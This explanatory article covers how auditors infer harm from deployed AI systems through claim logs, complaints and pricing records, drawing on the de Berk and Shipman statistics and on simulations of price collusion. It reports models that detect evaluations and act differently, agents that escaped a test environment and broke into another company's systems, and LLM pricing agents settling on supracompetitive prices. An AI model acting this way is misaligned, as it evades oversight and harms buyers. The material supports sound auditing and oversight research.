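# Detecting harm from deployed AI systems through transaction and institutional records

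## How harm can be inferred from records

Record-based detection means trying to infer how a deployed AI system affects people from institutional records, such as prices, trades, claim decisions, complaints and accident reports, without examining the software. Suppose a health insurer has to hand over its claim log in a lawsuit. The log shows 600 refusals signed under one doctor's name in twenty minutes, or one every two seconds. The insurer's own rules require a doctor to consider each file before refusing a claim, and nobody can read a medical file in two seconds. A statistician working for the patients concludes that a program picked the claims to refuse and the doctor only signed. She may well be right. ProPublica documented mass sign-off of this kind at the American insurer Cigna, though its reporters also had former employees to explain the numbers.

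Outsiders often cannot examine an AI system directly, although that would be simpler than inferring harm from records. Developers disclose little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which annually scores companies that build large general-purpose models, reported an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The 2025 edition added new indicators and companies, so the two averages are not fully comparable. Use and impact after release were among the most opaque areas. Firms resist giving access because it could expose trade secrets and personal data, and they may continue to resist even after a serious accident. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the aftermath of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts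 AI models. In the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

Access can also come too late. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not caught the problem beforehand and reversed the update about a week later (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*). An auditor who needed two weeks would have finished after that version had been withdrawn.

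Some systems pass their tests and still do harm in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a review for the US standards agency NIST, give several reasons to expect this: testers mostly work in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use, the same input can produce different outputs, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they act differently elsewhere. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says more firmly that some models can tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly.

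*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts post-release information into data on how companies integrate and use a model, data on use within particular applications, and data on impacts and incidents. The companies that run the systems hold most of the usage data. Outsiders have evidence to work with because impacts also leave entries elsewhere, such as in a clinic's accounts or a regulator's complaint file.

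### The vocabulary

A *record* is an entry about an event that an institution keeps or that parties share, such as a trade, a claim decision or a complaint. A *trace* is a pattern in records that an AI system's behaviour has produced. The two-second gaps are a trace only if software caused them, which somebody still has to show. The *baseline* is what one would expect to find in the records if the system were absent or harmless. For the insurer, that might be ten refusals an hour, spaced by the time it takes to read a file.

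A *screen* is a statistical test run on records to decide what deserves investigation. An example would be a rule that flags any doctor with more than fifty refusals in ten minutes. Failing a screen does not prove wrongdoing. Competition authorities have used screens against price-fixing cartels for years, mostly to open cases or choose between them. The OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022) reports that a screen is sufficient proof of a breach only in rare cases.

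A screen's quality depends on its *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless cases that it flags, and its *power*, the share of harmful cases that it flags. Calculating the chance that a flagged case is harmful also requires the *base rate*, the share of all tested cases that are harmful.

*Attribution* means showing that a harm seen in records came from a particular AI system and not from people, policy or chance. In markets, the harm is often a *supracompetitive price*, a price above the level that competing sellers would reach. The baseline is harder to establish than in the insurer's case because nobody may ever have charged the competitive price, so the analyst has to estimate it.

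### From a pattern to a cause

The statistician finds a departure from the baseline, rules out chance, rules out other causes, and attributes what is left to the system. Climate scientists reason in much the same way because they cannot rerun the planet without greenhouse gases, and they distinguish strictly between detecting a change and attributing it. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, uses "detection" to mean demonstrating that the climate has changed in some defined statistical sense, without giving a reason. It uses "attribution" to mean establishing the most likely causes of that change with some defined level of confidence.

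Whether the analyst finds the departure depends on what she measures. If she counts refusals over short intervals, 600 within twenty minutes are easy to spot. But if the doctor signs nothing else in a working month of 160 hours, they average one every sixteen minutes, and a check of monthly averages would not flag her. The IPCC similarly notes that global mean rainfall may be a poor indicator of greenhouse warming, because some regions get wetter while others get drier and the changes partly cancel. The baseline can also be wrong. If the analyst takes it from the insurer's logs of earlier years, and the insurer had already automated its refusals by then, she will find no change.

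The next explanation to consider is chance. If refusals arrived independently at an average of ten an hour, a given gap would be two seconds or shorter about once in 180 times, and ten such gaps in a row would have a probability below one in 10²². Those odds are low enough to dismiss chance without further analysis. Chance is harder to dismiss when the pattern is subtler or when someone went looking for it. A search of 20,000 doctor-afternoons with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would produce about 200 flags on average even if every doctor were blameless. The IPCC calls the underlying problem selection bias: people ask about an anomaly because it is large, so the observations that prompted the question are a poor basis for judging how surprising it is.

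The tiny probability also rules out only one explanation, that the refusals occurred independently at ten an hour. Several innocent explanations remain. The doctor may have read files all morning and signed them all after lunch. The time stamp may mark a batch upload rather than a decision. The insurer may have stopped covering a certain test, so that a refusal needed no medical judgement. Or one clinic's billing office may have sent in 600 claims with the same invalid code.

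To rule out such causes, an analyst checks for the traces each would leave. A batch upload should bunch the approvals as tightly as the refusals. Morning reading should leave entries for opened files, several minutes apart. A coverage change should begin on a known date and affect a single test, and a billing error should trace back to one clinic. The OECD describes a similar method for screening firms' conduct, in which the analyst picks markers that separate collusion from competition, then looks for outside shocks, such as a jump in input prices, that could explain the change in behaviour.

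Economists who study hidden behaviour test the excuses people offer for it. Dartmouth's *Eric Zitzewitz* (2013), a profile of one such economist, describes his study with Jonathan Reuter, which found that personal finance magazines were more likely to recommend mutual funds that advertised in their pages. The link remained after they accounted for past returns, expenses and the other characteristics normally used to rank funds. This is strong evidence against the stated reasons, but only those that somebody thought to measure. The statistician also can rule out only the reasons that were measured, and may lack the entries for opened files, because the insurer holds them and may not have handed them over.

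ISIpedia's *IPCC definitions*, which gives the panel's more recent wording, says the main challenge in attributing a change in the climate is to separate human influence from the climate's internal variability. For an impact, such as a failed harvest, the main challenge is often to separate climate change from other outside influences, such as changes in land use. The insurer's case is like the harvest, because chance can be ruled out quickly and nearly all the doubt is about rival causes.

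Even after excluding every rival explanation she can think of, she still has to connect the refusals to an automated system. The IPCC asks that a change be consistent with the expected response to the proposed cause and inconsistent with plausible alternatives that exclude it. She therefore needs to work out what automated refusal would look like. The same pairing of diagnosis and test should fail every time, whichever doctor is involved and whatever else is in the file, and the pattern should shift on the day the insurer updates its software. If all of this holds, she has established automation about as well as records allow.

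The type of automation is harder to infer from records. The Cigna system matched claims against a list of approved pairings of diagnosis and procedure, which takes no machine learning, but a learned model that reproduced such a list would leave the same refusals in the records. An investigator would need records that few institutions keep to tell the two apart. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends monitoring data full enough to retrace the sequence of system states, inputs, outputs and interactions that led to an incident. An ordinary claim log contains at most the input and the decision.

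Even if the timings show that refusals were automated, they don't show harm, because a refusal made in two seconds may be correct. To show harm, the statistician has to repeat the four steps with a different baseline. For instance, the statistician could have independent doctors re-read random samples of the fast refusals and of refusals made by hand, then compare how many they would overturn in each.

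### What inspecting, querying and reading records can each reveal

Inspection reveals the most about the system itself. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains that an auditor with access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and internal activity can mount stronger attacks on it, interpret it more thoroughly and retrain it to see what changes. The paper adds that documents about training and deployment help auditors design better-targeted tests. At the insurer, inspection would quickly show whether the program was a list or a learned model, but not whether doctors ever overruled it or what patients did after a refusal.

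Querying means sending the system inputs and reading its answers. Its great advantage is that the statistician controls the inputs, and could submit one claim twice with only the diagnosis changed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least this access, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system, works regardless of the system's internal design, and allows tests before any harm has occurred. The paper also holds that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That seems too strong, because the guarantee fails if the model detects that it is being tested or the operator doctors the answers.

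Goyal and colleagues tested the second possibility. They simulated a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, and trained detectors to catch the switch. Given only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the detectors scored about 0.50 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, and neither more data nor more computing power helped. Access to the model's raw score and internal layers added roughly 0.19 on average. When the task was to measure the gap between two groups' average predictions, outputs were nearly enough. A larger detector cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Both experiments used small artificial classifiers with five inputs, so the sizes of these effects will not carry over to an insurer's system. But the reason the two tasks differed should carry over, since the gap between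 groups is a property of the outputs, whereas a switch concerns how an output was produced. Even detectors with access to the internals of language models, tested in the same work, scored 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on other types.

Someone who reads a system's records is in a weaker position than someone who can query it, because she sees only the decisions and can't choose the cases. Seeing only the decisions means she needs more cases. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) simulates auditors who draw cases one at a time until they have enough evidence about a gap between groups. In one test they needed an average of 2,349 cases when they saw only the decisions and 708 when they saw the model's raw scores; in an easier test the figures were 191 and 77. A large insurer's log may hold millions of decisions, so needing about three times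 as many cases is often manageable. Being unable to choose the cases is a worse problem, because having a large number of records doesn't solve it. If nobody with a given diagnosis ever filed a certain claim, the log contains nothing about how the program would treat one.

Records contain the final outcome, after the program, the threshold someone set, the doctor who signed and the appeals desk have all affected it. That outcome determines whether a patient is harmed, and neither inspection nor querying reveals it. Because the decisions concern real customers, the operator also cannot prepare a special version for the auditor, as it can with queries. However, records are available only after the fact, and they show the combined effect of all those influences.

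### Who writes the record

Inferring harm from records assumes that the entries are reliable, which depends a good deal on who made them. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence that comes only from inside the company. It also requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information the company produces, or to test the controls over it.

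The operator, here the insurer, usually keeps the most detailed records and has the most to lose from them. It could falsify them or leave some out. The check for batch uploads would have been impossible if the insurer had logged refusals but not approvals.

A counterparty is a person or organization on the other side of a transaction, such as the clinic that filed a claim, a rival bidder, or the buyer of a share. It keeps its own record of events and often has an opposing interest, but it sees only its own dealings, so an investigator has to combine records from many counterparties to see a pattern. The investigator should get these records directly from the counterparties. When a company passes on electronic information it received from outsiders, the PCAOB requires auditors to find out how the company handled it and whether the company changed it, or to test the controls over that handling.

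Affected people write complaints, reviews and posts, which can include things that no institution logs, such as a test they skipped because of the bill. Dai and colleagues point out that one bad experience does not by itself imply a problem with the system, but many similar reports may. They also distinguish the person who writes a report from whoever collects it, which may be the system's operator, an organisation that uses the system (such as a hospital gathering its staff's reports on an AI note-taker) or an outside body such as a regulator. When people post reports that nobody collects, the failures that get attention tend to be funny or outrageous, and a less striking fault that affects a small group can go unnoticed.

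Independent bodies, such as regulators, courts and outside medical reviewers, have the least reason to distort their records. But they tend to see few cases, and those cases are not typical. An outside medical reviewer, for example, sees only the patients who kept appealing. Independent records are most useful for comparison with someone else's. In a study that Dartmouth summarises, Zitzewitz and Zinman compared ski resorts' snowfall reports with those of government weather stations. The resorts consistently reported more snow, and the difference grew at weekends, particularly at resorts that cater to experts or are within driving distance of a major city. Resorts may be in snowier places, which could explain a constant difference, but snow does not fall more heavily at weekends, when resorts have the most to gain from exaggerating.

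Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should do the work needed to resolve a conflict like this between sources, and they cannot make up for poor-quality evidence by collecting more of the same type. The statistician could not correct for a fault in the insurer's timestamps by adding another year of the insurer's log, but might be able to by obtaining a few hundred refusal notices from clinics, with the clinics' own dates of receipt.

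## When an unusual pattern counts as evidence

### How often a flag is right

The insurer's statistician started from one suspicious log, whereas a regulator who screens the records of 10,000 automated systems will flag some harmless ones by mistake, and nearly all of the systems may be harmless. Suppose that 1 per cent of the systems do harm, and that her screen has 90 per cent power and a 5 per cent false-positive rate. It flags 90 of the 100 harmful systems and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15 per cent, are correct.

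The screen flags only 5 per cent of harmless systems, but 85 per cent of the systems it flags are harmless. People often confuse these two shares and expect about 95 per cent of flagged systems to be harmful. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for Britain's Royal Statistical Society on medical staff suspected of murder, compares it to confusing the chance that a dog has four legs with the chance that a four-legged animal is a dog.

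The correct calculation uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of harm before the test by the *likelihood ratio*. This ratio is the probability of a flag if the system is harmful divided by the probability of a flag if it is harmless. Here the odds start at 1 to 99 and the ratio is 0.90/0.05, or 18, so the odds after a flag are 18 to 99, which is again a probability of about 15 per cent. The flag is useful evidence, but harm is still unlikely because the odds were very low before the test.

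The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, which the regulator seldom knows. If 10 per cent of the systems were harmful, two thirds of the flags would be correct, but if only 0.1 per cent were harmful, fewer than 2 per cent of the flags would be correct.

A second test helps a great deal if it is independent of the first, meaning that a harmless system flagged by the first test is no more likely than any other harmless system to be flagged by the second. With the same error rates, an independent second test of the 585 flagged systems would flag 81 harmful and about 25 harmless ones, so about 77 per cent of the systems flagged twice would be harmful. However, requiring both flags would miss 19 of the original 100 harmful systems. Two tests on the same log are also rarely independent. If half of the 495 false flags came from some lasting peculiarity, such as unusually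 sick patients, that also triggers the second test, about 260 harmless systems would be flagged twice and the share of correct flags would drop to 24 per cent. Checking the claim amounts against Benford's law, which describes how often each leading digit occurs in many natural sets of figures, would be a new test but would still rely on the insurer's log. The doctors who re-read a sample of refusals would provide a new source of evidence.

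### Searching many records

Analysts usually report how surprising a pattern is as a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance were at work. If they flag everything with a p-value below 0.05, their false-positive rate is 5 per cent per test. But after 20 independent tests on a harmless system, the probability of at least one flag is 64 per cent. Searching one set of records for an unusual day also raises the chance of a false positive. Green and colleagues note that if 1,000 events fall at random over a year, the chance of eight or more on a particular day is under 1 per cent, but the chance that some day has eight or more is about 93 per cent.

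*Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (2011) describes how English healthcare regulators monitored more than 200,000 indicators of excess mortality at once. The simplest way to limit false alarms across so many tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With a threshold of 0.05 and 200,000 tests, a result would count only if its p-value were below 1 in 4 million. This would flag few hospitals by mistake, but it would also miss many whose death rates were moderately too high.

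The analyst can apply the correction only if she knows how many tests there were. She doesn't know this if someone noticed a cluster first and tested it afterwards, because that person had in effect searched everywhere a cluster might have appeared. Statisticians compare this to a marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008) give the example of a lottery in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*. Once John Smith of the Da Costastraat in Leiden has won, one can calculate the chance that he would win, that somebody in his street would, or that somebody in Leiden would, and the data don't determine which of these is the right one to use.

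The reliable way to test a suspicion is to use records other than the ones that prompted it. If a statistician suspects an insurer because of one afternoon with 600 refusals, she should test her suspicion on records from other afternoons.

### The conviction of Lucia de Berk

In March 2003 a court in The Hague sentenced the nurse Lucia de Berk to life in prison for murdering patients, and in 2004 an appeal court convicted her of seven murders and three attempted murders. Suspicion had started at the Juliana Children's Hospital, where her ward recorded eight incidents (emergencies in which a patient needed resuscitation) during the period investigators examined. All eight happened while she was on duty, although she had worked only 142 of the 1,029 shifts. In a statistical report for the prosecutor, Henk Elffers put the probability that a nurse would encounter as many incidents as she had,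 on this ward and two others, at less than 1 in 342 million.

Elffers assumed that incidents fall on shifts at random. The probability that all eight would land in de Berk's 142 shifts is then about 1 in 9 million. He multiplied this by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, because the cluster had drawn attention to her. That gives about 1 in 335,000. The shift data for two wards at the Red Cross Hospital give about 1 in 73 and 1 in 14. Multiplying the three figures produces 1 in 342 million.

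But a product of p-values is not itself a p-value. A nurse with an ordinary record would have a p-value of about one half at each ward, so after twenty wards the product would be about one in a million. One option Meester and colleagues recommend is the statistician Ronald Fisher's method, which accounts for the number of p-values being multiplied. For the same three figures, it gives about 1 in 1.6 million.

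The multiplication by 27 is also hard to justify, because the cluster itself was what made people suspect a crime. Multiplying by 27 would have been right if somebody had already suspected murder on the ward and then checked every nurse. As it was, Elffers could as reasonably have multiplied by the number of nurses in the hospital or the country. Meester and colleagues therefore dropped the Juliana data and tested only the Red Cross wards. Pooling the two wards gave a probability of 0.0038, or about 1 in 260, and allowing for their different incident rates gave 0.022, or about 1 in 45. Both are above Elffers's own threshold of 1 in 1,000 for rejecting chance.

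Both calculations still assume that all nurses have the same incident rate. *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, 2010) lets the rate vary, for instance because some nurses call a doctor sooner, and calling a doctor is what creates an incident. Over de Berk's 201 shifts at the three wards, an average nurse would have 3.13 incidents, and de Berk had 14. If nurses are identical, the probability of 14 or more incidents, based on the pooled data, is 1 in 3.8 million. If their rates follow an exponential distribution, it is (3.13/4.13)¹⁴, or 1 in 49.

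Gill and colleagues call this variation modest, but it seems large to me, since it implies that two nurses picked at random would have rates that differ at least twofold two times out of three. Nobody had measured the real variation, so 1 in 49 can't be taken as the true probability either. But a figure that changes almost 80,000-fold with one untested assumption cannot support a conviction. Harmless claims programs will also differ in how often they refuse claims, and a baseline that ignores those differences makes ordinary programs look highly unusual. An analyst who can't measure the differences may prefer a safe test, which honest parties almost surely pass, given enough data, whatever their circumstances.

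The incident counts in the de Berk case were flawed in ways that better formulas could not have corrected. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021) reports that several medical experts classed incidents as suspicious explicitly because de Berk had been present. Investigators discarded incidents outside her shifts and relied largely on the memories of people who knew what the investigators were looking for. The hospital's director also did not tell them that there had been even more incidents on the ward two years earlier, when it had a different name.

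Green and colleagues use invented numbers to show how much bias in classifying deaths can matter. Deaths on a ward rise from 100 to 200 a year after an innocent nurse arrives, for reasons unrelated to her. Neutral experts would call 10 per cent of the deaths suspicious in both periods, so the number of suspicious deaths would double from 10 to 20. Experts who know about the nurse call 5 per cent suspicious before her arrival and 15 per cent after it, so the number rises sixfold, from 5 to 30.

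During the public debate, the econometrician Aart de Vos applied Bayes' rule to the case, in figures reported by Meester and colleagues. He started from a 1 in 100,000 chance of guilt and judged the cluster of incidents 7,000 times more likely if de Berk was guilty, which gives a probability of guilt of about 7 per cent. Toxic substances in two patients' blood (a factor of 50), a diary entry (5) and the absence of a confession (one half) raised this to about 90 per cent. Meester and colleagues object that such numbers can hardly be justified. Their objection matters because a single number can change the result greatly. Green and colleagues consider the toxicology weak, and without it the probability falls to about 15 per cent.

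The appeal judges wrote that probability calculations had played no part in their verdict, but Gill and colleagues argue that the verdict still relied on an intuitive sense of what was very improbable. After further medical evidence emerged, the courts retried the case and acquitted de Berk in 2010.

The Royal Statistical Society's guidance, written in response to cases like hers, recommends that experts state both the p-value and the size of the effect, and explain what a p-value means. It also recommends that investigators consult a panel independent of the suspect and of the employer, because hospital managers may find one bad nurse easier to accept than a mistake in their own staffing. It recommends blinding, so that a pathologist deciding whether a death is suspicious does not know who was on duty. The doctors who re-read the insurer's refusals should likewise not know which ones the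 software made.

Green and colleagues say that a cluster can weigh heavily alongside other evidence, and that failing to find such evidence after a careful search counts in the suspect's favour.

### Watching records as they arrive

A regulator may want to catch a harmful system before she has a full year's log. But if she recalculates an ordinary p-value every week and stops the first time it drops below 0.05, she will eventually flag every insurer. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) traces the remedy to Second World War armaments factories, where inspectors needed tests they could run continuously.

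The usual method is to keep a running sum. Each new case adds the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that outcome at the suspected rate divided by its probability at the expected rate. Suppose the regulator expects the insurer to refuse 10 per cent of claims and suspects that it refuses 20 per cent. A refusal adds log(0.20/0.10), or 0.69, and an approval adds log(0.80/0.90), or −0.12. The regulator raises an alarm when the sum reaches 3.0, because the whole sequence of decisions is then about 20 times as probable at the suspected rate as at the expected one.

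If the true rate is 20 per cent, the average case adds 0.044 and the sum takes roughly 70 cases to reach 3.0. By then the insurer will typically have refused about 14 claims, rather than the 7 the regulator expected. If the true rate is 10 per cent, the average case subtracts 0.037 and the sum drifts downwards. The chance that it ever reaches 3.0 is at most 1 in 20, however long she watches.

The threshold depends on the error rates the regulator will accept. A standard approximation is the natural logarithm of the ratio of power to false-positive rate. This gives 2.9 for 95 per cent power and a 5 per cent false-positive rate, and 4.6 for 99 per cent power and a 1 per cent false-positive rate. *Severe head injury in children*, a study of intensive care in England and Wales, used both thresholds.

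A long good record delays the alarm if the insurer's behaviour later worsens. After 2,000 harmless cases the sum would stand near −73, and a refusal rate of 20 per cent would take about 1,700 further cases to set off the alarm. Monitors therefore often reset the sum to zero whenever it turns negative. In the example, this shortens the average wait to about 50 cases. But it removes the 1 in 20 guarantee, and a harmless insurer would trigger the alarm about once every 600 cases. A regulator who uses the reset should set a higher threshold.

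*Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, describes a version with this reset that also adjusts for each patient's risk. In a test for doubled odds of death, a death adds 0.60 to the score if the patient had a 10 per cent risk of dying, but only 0.29 if the risk was 50 per cent. Surgeons therefore don't look worse just because they take on difficult cases. A regulator could do a similar calculation with complaints.

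The best-known trial of the method concerns Harold Shipman, an English family doctor convicted in 2000 of murdering 15 patients. A public inquiry later confirmed 215 victims. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied a sequential test retrospectively to deaths among his patients aged 65 and over between 1979 and 1997. The test could have raised an alarm in 1985 or only in 1997, depending on the data source and the doctors used for comparison. 1985 was 13 years before Shipman's arrest, but Spiegelhalter and Best point out that nobody had mortality data for individual family doctors then.

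Researchers at Imperial College London tested 1,009 family doctors using data from 1993, when suitable records began, to 1999. They allowed for unmeasured differences between patients and for the number of doctors tested. Shipman and 11 others crossed the threshold. Spiegelhalter and Best attribute the others' results mainly to deaths in care homes. One correct flag in 12 is a poor rate for a sample already known to include a prolific murderer. According to a witness statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the deaths of babies in hospital, Shipman's signal would have come an estimated 18 months before anyone raised concerns, but would not by itself have shown murder.

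Sequential tests have since helped to find poor care, which is much more common than murder. Since 2007 a national system has sent English hospitals monthly alerts on 122 diagnoses and procedures. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, these alerts were critical in triggering the investigation of Stafford Hospital, which revealed severe failings in emergency care.

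### Causes that imitate harm

The 11 other doctors really did have high death rates, but a test for chance can't identify the cause. Billett, Kendall and Old (2005), in *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates*, examined five of them and found 1.45 to 2.39 times as many deaths as the patients' age and sex predicted. The doctors with the highest ratios also had the largest share of deaths in nursing homes. Two experienced colleagues reviewed the notes of 153 dead patients and found no evidence of poor practice, though in 39 cases the notes contained too little information for either of them to endorse the death certificate. Billett and colleagues concluded that the five probably had unusually many nursing-home residents as patients. They also warned that this explanation could conceal poor care inside the homes, since nobody knew how many deaths to expect there.

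A changed mix of cases can mislead the regulator in the same way. Suppose the insurer has always refused 5 per cent of routine claims and 30 per cent of claims for experimental treatment. If experimental claims grow from a fifth of the total to three fifths, the overall refusal rate rises from 10 to 20 per cent. Her running sum was designed to detect that change, yet the insurer treats each type of claim as it always did. Comparing refusal rates within each type would reveal this, provided that the log records the type.

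A change in how events are recorded is harder to spot because it alters the evidence itself. Green and colleagues report that staff in some hospitals officially record a night-time death only when a doctor arrives in the morning, so it counts against the morning shift. An attentive nurse may also look more dangerous than a careless one, because the attentive nurse discovers deaths that the careless one would leave for the next shift. At the insurer, clerks might have sent incomplete claims back to clinics without logging them, while the new software logs each one as a refusal. Recorded refusals would then jump even though patients noticed no difference.

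A new policy may also take effect at the same time as the system. Around the time de Berk was promoted, her hospital began moving babies with genetic birth defects out of intensive care and onto wards like hers. A rise in deaths on a neonatal ward in England raised suspicions of misconduct until a doctor recognised that it had started on the day the ward changed its supplier of milk formula. An insurer that introduces software on 1 January may well introduce new contract terms on the same day.

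A before-and-after comparison includes all of these changes in the software's estimated effect. Adding a control group can remove the changes that both groups share. Suppose refusals rise from 10 to 20 per cent at the insurer that adopts the software, and from 12 to 18 per cent over the same period at a similar insurer without it. The difference between the two rises, 10 percentage points minus 6, suggests that the software added 4 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The two insurers need not start at the same level, but the analyst has to assume that without the software both rates would have risen by the same amount. She can check whether the rates moved together in earlier years. Even if they did, the assumption fails if the insurer bought the software because it expected a wave of doubtful claims.

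Comparison with similar doctors worked well in Shipman's case. Richard Baker's 2001 audit compared the number of death certificates Shipman had signed with the number expected based on other local doctors. According to Spiegelhalter and Best, it estimated an excess of 175 women and 49 men aged 65 or over, almost exactly the number of victims of that age whom the inquiry later confirmed. But choosing which doctors to compare takes local knowledge. Billett and colleagues note that this requires knowing, for example, which doctors share patients with their partners and which look after a care home.

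The control group also has to share any changes other than the software. If an insurer introduced new contract terms when it adopted the software, a comparison with another insurer cannot correct for those terms, but a comparison with claims under the new contract that staff still decide by hand might. A single control insurer is not enough, because an event that affected all of one insurer's claims would not average out, even with a million claims at each insurer. If ten insurers without the software had seen changes of between 1 and 11 points, a rise of 10 points at the insurer using it would be weak evidence that the software was responsible.

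The method also fails if the system affects the control group. Patients with expensive illnesses might leave the stricter insurer for its rival and push up refusals there, which would make the comparison understate the harm. This problem is hard to avoid in markets, because when one shop raises its prices, its competitors can more easily raise theirs, even if they don't use the same software.

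## Theory and simulation of tests on pricing records

In a simulation, economists choose the sellers' costs and the buyers' preferences. They can therefore calculate the competitive price, which they can rarely observe in real markets, and check whether pricing software ends up setting prices above it.

### Simulated sellers that settle on high prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known simulation of this kind, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. Competing sellers would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.93. A separate Q-learning program sets each seller's price. The program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each price it could charge, given the two prices charged in the previous period. It usually charges the price with the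 highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates the estimate based on the profit it earns. The programs cannot communicate, and nobody instructs them to cooperate.

Economists score the outcome with a collusion index:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 if the sellers earn what they would under competition and 1 if they earn what a monopolist would. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) ran a close copy of the simulation 500 times. The index averaged 0.65 and never fell below 0.13. The programs in the original simulation had also learned something like punishment. If one cut its price, the other responded with low prices for several periods before the punishment faded.

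These programs learn slowly. Each of Eschenbaum and Meylahn's runs lasted a million periods, which would take more than 2,700 years at one price a day. Competitors could also easily exploit such a program. Some economists doubt that the programs collude at all. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes work showing that high prices can also arise because the programs try too few alternatives. Buyers pay the same in either case, but the remedy would differ.

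Language models don't need the long training because they already have general knowledge. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) used two copies of GPT-4 to set prices for two competing sellers in the same type of market. In every period, each copy received its production cost, the prices, sales and profits from the last 100 periods, and the notes it had written for itself. It received no information about how demand depended on price or whether its competitor was a computer.

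Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, with 21 runs of 300 periods for each. Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority, and neither mentioned collusion. The first also contained a warning against actions that undermine profitability, and the second a statement that a seller who charges less than its competitor typically sells more. Prices exceeded the competitive level under both prompts, but they were substantially higher under the first, and total profits came close to a monopolist's.

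The models' notes often mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset runs to an earlier period, replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the model choose again. It chose substantially higher prices. They report that their main results also hold with the newer GPT-5.2, with sellers that use different pricing agents, and in auctions.

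The 2026 evidence is mixed on whether prices stay high when sellers use different software, a question that matters for real markets. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two patient copies of the model DeepSeek-R1 settled on prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. The gap fell to 10 per cent when one seller pursued only short-term profit, and to 7 per cent when one seller had less access to its competitor's past prices. When one seller was a Q-learning program, the gap was between 2 and 8 per cent. But it was still 21 per cent when a larger model was paired with a smaller one, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

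Lee tested markets of four sellers run by the cheapest models from four companies, with 20 runs for each of eleven combinations. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05.

| Models running the four sellers | Collusion index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
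| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones. The market with one of each model came close to competition, but it no longer differs significantly from the average uniform market after correcting for the seven mixed markets tested. Keppo and colleagues found that four identical sellers kept prices only 11 per cent above the competitive level, whereas Lee's four Claude sellers kept them 44 per cent above it. The number of sellers and the variety of their software therefore predict little about collusion unless one also knows which models the sellers use.

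Lee's results also show how an investigator could misread the records. Buyers paid the most in the GPT sellers' markets, but an investigator could mistake those markets for fiercely competitive ones because they have the lowest index. The index was low because prices had drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers left and profits collapsed. In the mixed markets, Gemini tended to hold prices up but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and took its customers. An investigator who started with the seller that gained most would therefore be looking at a follower instead of Gemini.

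### Auditing one seller's record

A regulator can rarely calculate the index for a real market, because she doesn't know the sellers' costs or how much they would have sold at other prices. Hespanhol and Aswani (2020) proposed an early alternative in *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments*. Their test takes both sellers' prices and a measure of outside shocks to demand, then checks whether the departures from competitive pricing look like ordinary error. To use it, the regulator has to assume a formula for demand and a distribution for the errors.

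The audit in Hartline, Long and Zhang's *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) requires neither assumption and uses one seller's record at a time. It tests whether the seller could have earned more by charging different prices. For each round of selling, the seller's software records the probability it assigned to each possible price, the price it posted, and the quantity it sold. This transcript contains no code and no competitors' prices.

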